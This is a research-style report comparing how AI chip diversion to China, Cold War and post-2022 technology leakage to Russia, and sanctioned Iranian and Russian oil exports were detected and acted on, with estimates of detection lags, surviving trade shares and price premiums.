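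At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be going to China. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Faisal reports in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) that the servers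 held H200 and B200 chips.

Epoch AI had treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as different firms with different suppliers. They may still be different firms, since one firm can buy servers on another's behalf. But if some of Company-1's purchases also appear in Megaspeed's import records, Epoch AI's total of 282,000 H100e in alleged diversions includes those purchases twice.

### Huawei's chips from TSMC

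Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs AI chips called Ascend and competes with Nvidia in China. TSMC manufactured an early version. American rules that took effect in September 2020 then barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing) made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government. Reuters reported that month that TSMC had traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and had stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules.

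The quantities emerged only later. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies. A month later, Reuters reported an estimate of nearly 3 million (often given as 2.9 million) by Lennart Heim, then at RAND. Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

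Huawei's later 910C chip combines two dies and does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths as many as an H100. Even the lower figure of 2.9 million dies would have matched about 1.1 million H100s if every die had gone into a working 910C. This is an upper limit, because some dies fail during packaging and each chip also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. But it is well above the median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips from Epoch AI, whose twelve cases do not include these dies.

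TSMC failed to screen the order properly. It could see the chip's complete layout and had an earlier Ascend design to compare it with, whereas a seller of finished servers cannot see what its customer intends. TSMC seems to have accepted the customer's account of what the chip was for. Counting chips as they left the factory would not have exposed the diversion, because every die was properly ordered, paid for and recorded, but under the wrong customer. The proof came from a finished product that Huawei was selling, and a state that kept such chips in a secret data centre would offer no samples for anyone to take apart.

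### How long discovery and response took

The date of the charges can serve as a proxy for the date of proof in the two American cases, because prosecutors bring charges when they think their evidence will convince a jury, although a jury may still disagree.

| | Supermicro | Megaspeed | TSMC and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspect delivery | Between January and June 2024 | After November 2023 | Probably 2023 |
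| First known warning | Late 2024, company holds and audit | June 2025, Nvidia's list | October 2024, teardown |
| Public exposure | March 2026 | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| Proof | March 2026, charges | December 2026, charges | October 2024, teardown |
| Action | March 2026, arrests | November 2026, new rule | October 2024, TSMC stops shipments |
| Detection lag | 20 to 26 months | Up to 37 months | About 10 to 21 months |
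| Response lag | Days | None after the charges | Weeks |

The starting date for TSMC is inferred from when the 910B came into use, in 2023. For Supermicro, investigators may have had proof as early as the December 2025 inspection, depending on when they obtained the camera footage. If they did, the detection lag would be about three months shorter and the response lag about three months longer.

The response lags are short partly because prosecutors keep an investigation secret until they are ready to make arrests, so proof and action become public together. The wait between warning and action is more informative, and it was about 15 months for Supermicro and 17 for Megaspeed. During the Supermicro wait, at least $510 million of servers went to China. By Epoch AI's conversion, those servers held about 29,000 H100e. If they ran continuously at half their rated speed from mid-May 2025 until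 the indictment, they could have done about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hundreds of times the limit MIRI's draft treaty would set for a single training run.

The average lag in these cases is likely to be too low, because it covers only schemes that somebody has found. The strictest chip controls date only from October 2023, so a scheme that takes five years to uncover could not yet be among the known cases. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said that most investigations take years, so those now under way may not produce charges for several more. An earlier case involving Supermicro took longer. Between 2001 and 2003 the company sold computer equipment that reached Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it pleaded guilty in 2006, five years after the first sale.

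### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US government's main regulatory response came in an interim rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes three main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and firms need one to transfer them within those countries. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.
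- Anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. The rules presume that it is one until they do.

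The licence requirement would have made the most difference to Megaspeed. Buyers with a Singaporean address are no longer exempt, and an intermediary such as Aivres would need a licence to send chips to Singapore or Malaysia even if it had bought them lawfully in the United States. Under the old rules, a Chinese company could also rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The remote-access control covers such rentals, which Megaspeed said were its business. Many of its sites leased capacity to Alibaba.

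The rule would help less against a scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro. If Company-1 was in one of the five countries, BIS would now see its orders before shipment and could ask about power supplies and data centres. But the documents BIS reviewed would come from the same people who allegedly forged leases for Supermicro's auditors. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, the rule adds no new way to inspect servers after delivery. It also does nothing about chips already in China, and a front company can move to a country that isn't on the list.

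Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are also exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This spares American cloud companies much paperwork, but an American address is not strong evidence of an American user. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up a fake real estate company in Tampa as a front and that 400 A100s had reached China through the scheme.

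The foundry provision addresses the failure at TSMC by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer and its customer. McGuire writes that the rule reimposes Biden administration restrictions that the government had not fully enforced. Whether the provision works will depend on how carefully manufacturers check who is behind a design and whether BIS checks the manufacturers.

BIS will need more people for this work. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls. BIS may not have had much say in the rule it now has to enforce. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

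## Western electronics and machine tools in Soviet and Russian weapons

Western governments tried to keep their technology out of Moscow's weapons during the Cold War, and have tried again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The delivery and discovery dates of one Cold War sale are known almost to the month, and economists have unusually good statistics on how much trade has continued despite the bans since 2022.

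### CoCom and the Toshiba milling machines

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their technology controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, which included Japan and most of the Western allies, agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries. CoCom had no inspectors, so each government had to license and police its own exporters.

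The Christian Science Monitor reported that in 1980 the Soviet Union wanted Japanese equipment that could cut submarine propellers quiet enough to escape detection. The job required special milling machines, which no CoCom member could lawfully sell to Moscow. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, took the $17 million contract anyway, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied computer controls. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation that King's College London describes as linked to the KGB.

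The machines left Japan under a false description. According to an account by the Japanese firm Timewell, Toshiba Machine signed the contract in April 1981 and shipped four machines between December 1982 and June 1983. The machines could move along nine axes at once, but the company described them as two-axis machines, and Japan's trade ministry certified that they needed no export approval. More machinery followed, as did software for machining propellers in June 1984. Anyone who watched one of the machines run could have seen that the description was wrong, but the ministry evidently accepted the paperwork.

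A dismissed employee of the trading house that brokered the sale exposed it by reporting it to the authorities in Paris in December 1985 and later to the US embassy in Japan.

Getting from his report to proof took more than a year. According to the chronology in CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst's personal account that the agency has since declassified, American officials confronted Japan with their first intelligence in early or mid-1986, and Japan denied the allegations. A US defence under secretary tried again in December with better evidence, but Japan rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting, and Norway soon began a serious investigation. Japan started its own only in April, after the American press had reported the story, and admitted the violation between May and July.

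The detection lag, counted from the first shipment, was about four years if the January 1987 evidence counts as proof, and about four and a half if only Japan's admission does. The response lag is harder to define because the known deliveries had ended in 1984, before any response could stop them. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case", the three-year statute of limitations for the sale of the eight milling machines had already expired. The US Congress passed trade sanctions against the firms that August, more than five years after the first machines left Japan.

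American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had the technology from French equipment (*Toshiba*, Los Angeles Times, September 1987). If Toshiba was right, the sale did less damage, but it went undetected for just as long.

The CIA analyst also explains why officials took so long to act on their suspicions. One senior Defense Department official had insisted that he knew Kongsberg and that the company was clean. State Department officials at first bypassed some of their own colleagues to brief Japan faster. Once the intelligence began to hurt their case against trade sanctions, they demanded that every analysis reflect the view of the whole intelligence community, which they knew would take longer. Another official said the CIA should publish only what it could prove in court. A second set of allegations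 never met that standard. In August 1987 the CIA found "strong—but not conclusive" evidence that Toshiba itself had been supplying microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied any wrongdoing. Officials in a state that monitors a compute agreement might likewise be reluctant to act on what its analysts find.

The Toshiba sale was a small part of a much larger Soviet effort. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996), a few American officials suspected in the 1970s that Soviet intelligence was systematically collecting Western technology, but nobody documented it until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over 4,000 photographed KGB documents on the programme. One US government report concluded that Western countries were in effect "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup", according to Air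 & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*. A single source inside the KGB had exposed a programme that had run for most of a decade, but knowing about the programme didn't reveal each purchase. Toshiba Machine's first shipment came more than a year after the French president told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov in the summer of 1981.

### How much still reached Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments banned the sale of many goods to Russia. They prioritized the roughly 50 customs categories most important for weapons, such as integrated circuits, radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Researchers call these battlefield goods, though many also go into civilian products.

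*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) measured the ban's effect using Russian customs records of individual shipments. The study comes from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, and an international working group on sanctions. Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month from January 2021 to February 2022. Monthly imports fell by 45% in the first five months after the ban, but were back at $1.04 billion by the last five months of 2022. They averaged $932 million from January to October 2023, only 10% below the pre-war level. (The study's total for those ten months, $8.77 billion, works out at $877 million a month, or 16% below.) Imports of a broader set of "critical components", which includes car parts, were down by 29%.

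The surviving trade share for battlefield goods is therefore between 84% and 90%, if pre-war trade is a fair guide to what Russia would have bought without the ban. The pre-war average may be too high or too low for this purpose. It includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia stocked up and imports averaged $1.59 billion a month. Without those three months, the average is about $890 million a month, roughly the same as in 2023. But a country fighting a large war would want far more electronics than in peacetime, so without a ban Russia would probably have imported more than any pre-war average.

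Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, dealt with this problem by comparing banned products with similar products that nobody had banned. If imports of both would otherwise have moved together, the difference between them is the effect of the ban. They also used Russian customs records, up to the end of 2023. Direct imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 62% (55% in the abstract of a version published in December 2025). But imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by about 150%, and nearly all of the increase was in goods made elsewhere, mostly in the countries that had imposed the bans. Counting all routes, imports of banned products fell by 27%.

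That average covers thousands of products, many of them with no military use. For the critical components that go directly into weapons, Egorov and colleagues found no reduction in imports. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian data showing that companies based in the sanctioning countries made 95% of about 2,800 foreign parts found in Russian weapons. Russia had not managed to replace these parts with Chinese ones and evidently had not needed to.

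Newer estimates are much more favorable to the controls. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), also from the KSE Institute, finds that Russia's imports of battlefield goods have been down by more than half for an extended period, and that China now supplies about 75% of them.

| Estimate | Records | Goods | Surviving trade share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs, January to October 2023 | Battlefield goods | 84 to 90% |
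| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs, January to October 2023 | Critical components | 69 to 71% |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian customs, to December 2023 | All banned products | 73% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Exporting countries' customs, to 2025 | Battlefield goods | Under 50% |

The first and last rows cover nearly the same goods, and they probably differ mainly because of the records used. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, and the shipment records that researchers obtain unofficially are incomplete after 2023. The newer estimate therefore relies on other countries' reported exports to Russia. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the first edition of the same series, acknowledge that this systematically undercounts evasion, with China and Hong Kong apparently responsible for much of the gap. The Russian records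 are the better guide for 2023. There may have been a real decline in later years, but nobody outside Russia has the data to measure it.

OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that China recorded $1.9 billion of exports of these goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, or about $317 million a month. In Russian records for 2023, shipments from China averaged about $467 million a month. The 2025 figure is about a third lower, which could reflect less trade, less reporting or both.

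### Rerouting in the trade records

Two countries normally record every shipment between them, one as an export and the other as an import. A shipment that appears in only one country's records may have been diverted on the way. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, compared these records for exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, and trucks from Europe can reach them through Russian territory.

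Suppose Germany records $10 million of bearings sold to the Kyrgyz Republic, and the Kyrgyz customs service records $4 million of bearings from Germany. The other $6 million may have been unloaded in Russia. One mismatch proves little, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the price and exporters don't, and goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next. So Chupilkin and colleagues looked at whether the gap changed over time. From 2017 to 2021 the two sets of records roughly matched. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion worth of recorded exports was missing from the import records.

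Sloppy wartime bookkeeping could explain some of that, but it alone would not be expected to lower the ratio more for goods on the EU's sanctions lists than for other goods. The ratio fell about 18% further for sanctioned goods with both civilian and military uses than for unsanctioned goods, and about 30% further for sanctioned industrial goods.

The missing goods made up about half of the abnormal rise in European exports to the three countries. The whole rise equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. In a 2025 version, *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin and colleagues note that the rise made up for more than half of the lost trade in many individual products. Most of Russia's supply came by larger routes through China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

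Researchers found this pattern in the statistics much faster than anyone found the Toshiba sale. The new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. Less than a year later, in February 2023, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, with which all three researchers are affiliated, publicised an early version of the study, according to Usov in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*. The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia the same month. The excess exports shrank after that but remained substantial for the rest of 2023.

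Russia's electronics imports from India show how quickly pressure can work once a surge is visible. In 2023, Russia imported between $1 million and $10 million of certain electronics from India each month. According to Risinger and colleagues, this rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July, the US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could lose access to the American financial system if they handled such trade. By September, imports had fallen to $7 million.

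The method has serious gaps, however:

- Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates import so many of these goods for lawful purposes that researchers cannot pick out the part that continues to Russia. The same is true of China on a larger scale.
- Some countries report late or not at all. As of April 2026, Kazakhstan's latest detailed figures were from February 2024, and the Emirates, which had supplied about 5% of Russia's battlefield goods in 2023, published none.
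- The totals name no buyer or seller, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof against a particular firm.

A state under sanctions can also deliberately degrade its records. The Insider's *Covering their trail* reports that Russian customs data for 2025 lack shipments in 180 categories of high-tech goods that appeared in earlier data, although the importers were still in business. The most reliable estimates of leakage came from records that Russia was not yet hiding.

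### What Russia pays

Export controls can do some good by making goods more expensive, even if they don't stop any shipments. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when Russia bought them from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Fortune (2025) reports from the study that the median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price doubled. Anyone looking only at the value of trade would have wrongly concluded that Russia was getting far more bearings.

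The same applies to the surviving trade shares above, which are measured in dollars. If Russia spends 90% of what it used to and pays 50% more for each item, it gets only 60% as many items.

The true premium is hard to estimate. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that by 2025 Russia was paying about 300% more than China's other customers for the same categories of battlefield goods, or four times the price. But Russia's average premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Part of the Chinese premium predates the invasion and may reflect Russian buyers choosing better versions of a product. Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the price per kilogram of banned products as a whole, possibly because Russia switched to cheaper varieties. The evidence for a large premium on goods from China is fairly good, but the 300% figure does not apply to Russia's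 imports in general.

Export controls on machine tools, the goods at issue in the Toshiba case, raised Russia's costs without cutting its supply. Russia used to buy nearly all its computer-controlled machine tools from the countries that now ban their sale. It switched to Chinese suppliers and was paying a premium of nearly 300% by 2025. These tools are the only group of battlefield goods that Russia now imports more of than it did before the controls.

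### Cheap chips and costly servers

Russia's trade in battlefield goods is similar in value to AI chip smuggling. The $8.77 billion Russia spent on these goods in ten months of 2023 would have bought about 280,000 H100s at 2025 prices. But Russia's purchases went through a huge number of small deals. The largest seller Bilousova and colleagues identified, a Hong Kong company, accounted for less than 2% of the total, and the top fifteen together for about 14%. By contrast, two cases dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged AI chip diversions. Large schemes are easier to find, so AI chip smuggling is probably less concentrated than that list. But a buyer who needs thousands of servers still has few places to get them.

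Risinger and colleagues contrast the dummy servers of the Supermicro case with Russia's more ordinary supply, which depends on many distributors and on countries that don't observe the controls. Closing one channel therefore hurts a server smuggler more than a seller of cheap components. Once delivered, a microcontroller needs only a place on a circuit board, so the authorities have no later chance to find it, whereas AI servers need a building with a large power supply for as long as they run.

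A price premium should also matter more for AI than for weapons. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 worth of foreign chips. Paying four times the normal price for the chips would add $30,000, or 3%, to the missile's cost. If servers make up two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, the same premium would triple the total. A government that badly wanted the computing power might still pay, but it would get much less for its money.

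The Toshiba machines were hard to find even though they were few, large and expensive. Once they had crossed the border, Western inspectors could not examine them, and evidence that the Soviet Union wanted such machines did not show that it had them. AI servers in a closed military site would be similarly hard to confirm from outside, although their power use would give observers more evidence.

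## Russian and Iranian oil under sanctions

The largest oil tankers are about 330 metres long and load at known terminals, so they are much easier to follow than a crate of servers. Private firms track most of the oil that leaves Iran and Russia and publish estimates within weeks. But both countries have kept selling oil for years, which makes it a good test of how much early detection can limit evasion by itself.

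### Two regimes with different aims

The United States wants its sanctions on Iran to cut the country's oil exports. In 2018 it withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, which had lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and that November it reimposed the sanctions. A waiver for some buyers expired in May 2019. Since then, apart from a short break in 2026, any barrel Iran has exported counts as leakage.

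The Western measures against Russia, by contrast, aimed to reduce its oil income while keeping its oil on the world market to avoid a price shock. In December 2022 the European Union stopped buying most Russian crude that came by sea. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia also capped the price for other buyers at $60 a barrel. Western firms could keep shipping and insuring the oil only if the seller attested that the price was under the cap.

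High Russian export volumes therefore don't show that the price cap is being evaded. The cap applies only to oil shipped using Western services, and a group of twelve insurers, most of them Western, covers about 95% of the world's tankers. A ship that uses none of these services can carry Russian oil at any price, and *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that this doesn't technically violate the sanctions. The figures that matter for judging the cap are the share of Russian oil shipped without Western services and the price Russia gets.

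### How much oil Iran has exported

The best annual series is in the *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The EIA has no data of its own on this trade and relies on the tracking firm Vortexa. Exports of crude and condensate (a very light oil) averaged 2.01 million barrels a day in 2018. That is probably too low a baseline, because exports were already falling by the end of the year. *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, from the Washington energy research group EPRINC, gives a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day before the sanctions.

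| Period | Thousand barrels a day | Share of 2018 average | Share of earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 370 | 18% | 13% |
| 2022 | 992 | 49% | 35% |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 74% | 53% |
| 2025 (to China only) | 1,380 | 69% | 49% |
| March 2026 | about 2,000 | 99% | 71% |
| August 2026 | 220 to 255 | 11 to 13% | 8 to 9% |

The last two columns are estimates of the share of trade that survived. The low point in 2020 exaggerates the effect of sanctions because the pandemic also reduced demand for oil. By 2024, somewhere between half and three-quarters of the trade had survived.

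The 2025 figure comes from Kpler, another tracking firm, as reported by the news outlet Iran International. It was only 7% lower than in 2024, although Washington had resumed what it called "maximum pressure" and Iran had fought a war with Israel in June. Leaving out other buyers changes the figure little, because China was by then almost the only buyer of Iranian crude. EPRINC puts recent exports higher, at roughly 2 million barrels a day. If EPRINC counts refined products, that would explain much of the gap, because Kpler estimates that Iran exported another 446,000 barrels a day of naphtha and fuel oil in 2025.

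The war of 2026 had a much larger effect, though not at first. Vortexa's *Iran Crude Situation Report* (2026) describes a surge of exports from 16 to 22 February, just before the strikes that began the war. Vortexa thinks Iran was deliberately moving oil out ahead of the disruption, as it had in June 2025, when tankers loaded cargoes that had no confirmed buyer. (The text message in the Supermicro case about speeding up shipments before 13 May had the same logic.)

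The US Navy then blockaded Iran's ports. Exports were still 1.4 million barrels a day in April, according to International Energy Agency figures in Iran Daily's *US blockade fails to halt Iranian 1.4m bpd crude exports in April*. By early June they had fallen by 89%, to a six-year low, as Hilotin reports in *Iran oil exports collapse*. An interim deal on 17 June waived sanctions for 60 days and ended the blockade. Iranian officials soon claimed that exports were back at their pre-war level of 1.66 million barrels a day, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* (2026).

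The United States reinstated the blockade on 14 July. In the seven weeks that followed, no Iranian crude got through the Strait of Hormuz to China, according to three tracking firms cited in Gulf Times' *US blockade succeeds where sanctions failed as Iran oil exports stall* (2026), a Reuters story. Iran could sell only what was already in tankers off Asia. The US Navy was still enforcing the blockade in early December, according to *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) by UANI, a group that campaigns for tougher sanctions on Iran. Cargoes worth about $1 billion have got around the blockade by land and sea, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026). By comparison, the EIA estimates that Iran earned $43 billion from crude in 2024, before discounts.

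The figures from April 2026 onwards therefore measure a naval blockade, and say little about what sanctions can do.

### Russia's shadow fleet

Russia responded to the price cap with a shadow fleet of old tankers whose ownership and insurance are obscure. The KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) estimates that Russia exported 5.4 million barrels of crude and oil products a day by sea in October 2026, and that the shadow fleet carried two-thirds of this, or 3.6 million barrels a day. It counts 184 shadow tankers that month, 93% of them more than 15 years old.

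The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air reached a similar estimate. Its *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) estimates that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil in October and other shadow tankers about 3%. Ships owned or insured in the G7 countries and their allies carried the remaining 37%, and the price cap can directly affect only these ships.

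In the first months of the price cap, Russia had to sell its oil at a steep discount. By its finance ministry's figures, Urals, its main export blend, sold for an average of about $49 a barrel in January 2023, some $33 less than Brent, the international benchmark. Before the invasion, the two prices had usually been within a few dollars of each other. By September 2023, the discount had narrowed to about $11. The early discount was not due to the cap alone, because the EU embargo had also forced Russia to find buyers much further away.

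In October 2026 Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude, the most in Wickenden's records, which begin in January 2022. If it shipped about as much as in September, 3.7 million barrels a day, it earned about €95 a barrel, far above the original cap. War in the Gulf had pushed up oil prices.

Iran's discounts are harder to establish. The EIA cites press reports from September 2023 of $13 off the Brent price for Iran's lighter crude and $20 for its heavier crude, whereas EPRINC gives only $2 to $4. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods, but Iran's sales are so opaque that either could be wrong.

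### Finding a ship that has gone dark

International rules require large ships to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and heading. It also broadcasts the ship's draft (how deep it sits in the water), so an observer can tell that a tanker has taken on cargo. A crew that wants to hide a visit to an Iranian port can switch the transponder off or make it broadcast a false position.

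A gap in a tanker's transmissions is a clue to where it has been. If a tanker stops transmitting near the Strait of Hormuz and reappears ten days later, sitting lower in the water, an analyst can work out which ports it could have reached in that time and look for satellite images of their berths. Radar satellites can image ships at night and through cloud. If the tanker transfers its oil to another ship at sea, both ships' signals often disappear near the same place at the same time. Port records help show where the oil landed, although sellers relabel cargoes. From 2020 on, the EIA counts Iranian crude recorded as bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam or an unknown destination as going to China.

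The tracking firm Windward used several of these methods on Iran in the autumn of 2026. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that Windward was following 47 Iran-linked tankers in the Gulf, 22 of which had gone dark. None of the 25 still transmitting had shown a change in draft that suggested loading since 17 September. To check the dark tankers, Windward ran automated detection on satellite images of Kharg Island, Iran's main export site, from 18 September to 1 November. This was feasible because there were only two loading terminals to watch, and Windward found no dark tanker at either.

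Satellite radar also indicates that AIS records miss a lot of activity at Russian ports. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares a radar measure of port activity with AIS records. After the invasion, the ratio of radar activity to AIS activity roughly doubled at Russia's western ports, and the gap was largest after the December 2022 embargo. The gap opened because the AIS figures fell, which is consistent with ships still coming but with their transponders off. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, and the study does not estimate how many barrels of oil the gap represents.

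### Counting the hidden oil

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to measure hidden shipments worldwide from 2017 to 2023. They used more than 330 million AIS records, covering about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year, and scored each voyage for suspicious behaviour:

- A voyage that started or ended at a port in a country under oil sanctions scored 1.
- Any other voyage scored 1 if it had both a suspicious AIS gap and odd movements, such as a long detour, and 0.5 if it had only one of these. A gap was suspicious if it was unusually long for that ship and the ship could have used it to visit a sanctioned port or meet another tanker.
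- All other voyages scored 0.

They averaged each ship's scores and added its age, the size of its operator's fleet, the safety record of its flag state and how often it sat idle. An algorithm called K-means then sorted the ships by similarity into two groups, "dark" and "white". It needed no list of known smugglers to learn from, which was useful because no reliable list existed.

Finally, they counted the voyages that dark ships made from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, and assumed every ship was full. (They left out North Korea, where sanctions restrict imports such as fuel.) They estimated that an average of 555 tankers carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, or about 2.2 million barrels a day.

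Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe this as nearly half of global seaborne crude exports and also as 7% of all crude exports. Both figures cannot be shares of the real trade. By their own account, more than three-quarters of the world's crude travels by sea, so if 7% of all crude exports is right, the share of seaborne exports can be at most about 9%. The "half" is a share of the seaborne exports recorded in a UN database, which must be missing most shipments. The database also shows world seaborne exports falling by nearly 50% in January 2023, when no such fall occurred.

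The tonnage is also uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put it at 7.8 million tonnes a month in a February 2025 version of their paper, and their estimate was 19% higher in the July version. Assuming that ships were full raises the estimate, while leaving out some 700 tankers a year that never transmitted lowers it. K-means always produces the number of groups the user specifies, even if the ships don't divide that way. The supposed dark fleet made up its largest share of the world's tankers, 29.7%, in 2017, when the Iran nuclear deal was still in force, so some of these ships were probably just old and badly run.

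Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues trace about 117 million tonnes of crude to China from all four countries over the seven years, but Vortexa's estimates, as published by the EIA, imply about 150 million tonnes from Iran alone in 2020 to 2023. The main reason for the gap is probably that the academic method follows only direct voyages and misses oil that changes ships on the way.

The trackers' estimates of current totals are much closer. Vortexa's and Kpler's estimates of how much oil Iran loaded in August 2026 were within about 15% of each other. FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), which relays Windward's analysis, reports that sanctioned ships carried 63% of Russia's crude that month. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), which draws on a different analysis, gives 67% for the same month.

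### Days to detect, years to respond

Windward's check of Kharg Island ended on 1 November, and the results were public by 4 November. Estimates of Iran's August loadings were published on 1 September, and estimates of Russia's exports usually appear within two to five weeks. A tracker can therefore spot a hidden loading within days if it has a usable image, and can measure the whole trade within about a month. Finding the customer is harder, and the KSE Institute could not identify the destination of 47% of the shadow fleet's shipments in October.

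The time from identification to sanctions is much longer and varies widely. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found a satellite image of the tanker *Roma* loading crude at Kharg Island on 20 August 2022 with its transponder off. A ship keeps its registration number for life, and the EIA lists *Roma*'s number, under the name *Amor*, among tankers that carried Iranian crude every year from 2021 to 2024. At least nine other tankers did so every year from 2020 to 2024. The EIA gives no sanction dates, so either the United States was slow to sanction these ships or they kept carrying Iranian crude after it did.

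The US Treasury sanctioned another twelve vessels in February 2026, after they had carried hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Iranian products, according to Enerdata's *US Treasury targets Iranian oil shadow fleet, 12 ships sanctioned* (2026). The law has also been slow to change. The United States did not widen its sanctions to cover the ports, ships and refineries that handle Iranian oil until April 2024, after Iran's exports to China had grown by almost 870,000 barrels a day in three years, according to the EIA.

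The response has been weak mainly because the largest buyers never joined the bans. China took 97% of Iran's crude exports in 2024. It does not recognise unilateral American sanctions, and its buyers are mostly small independent refineries that probably have little business in the United States to lose. China and India are the largest buyers of Russian oil. Exposing a shipment achieves little if the buyer's government does not object to it.

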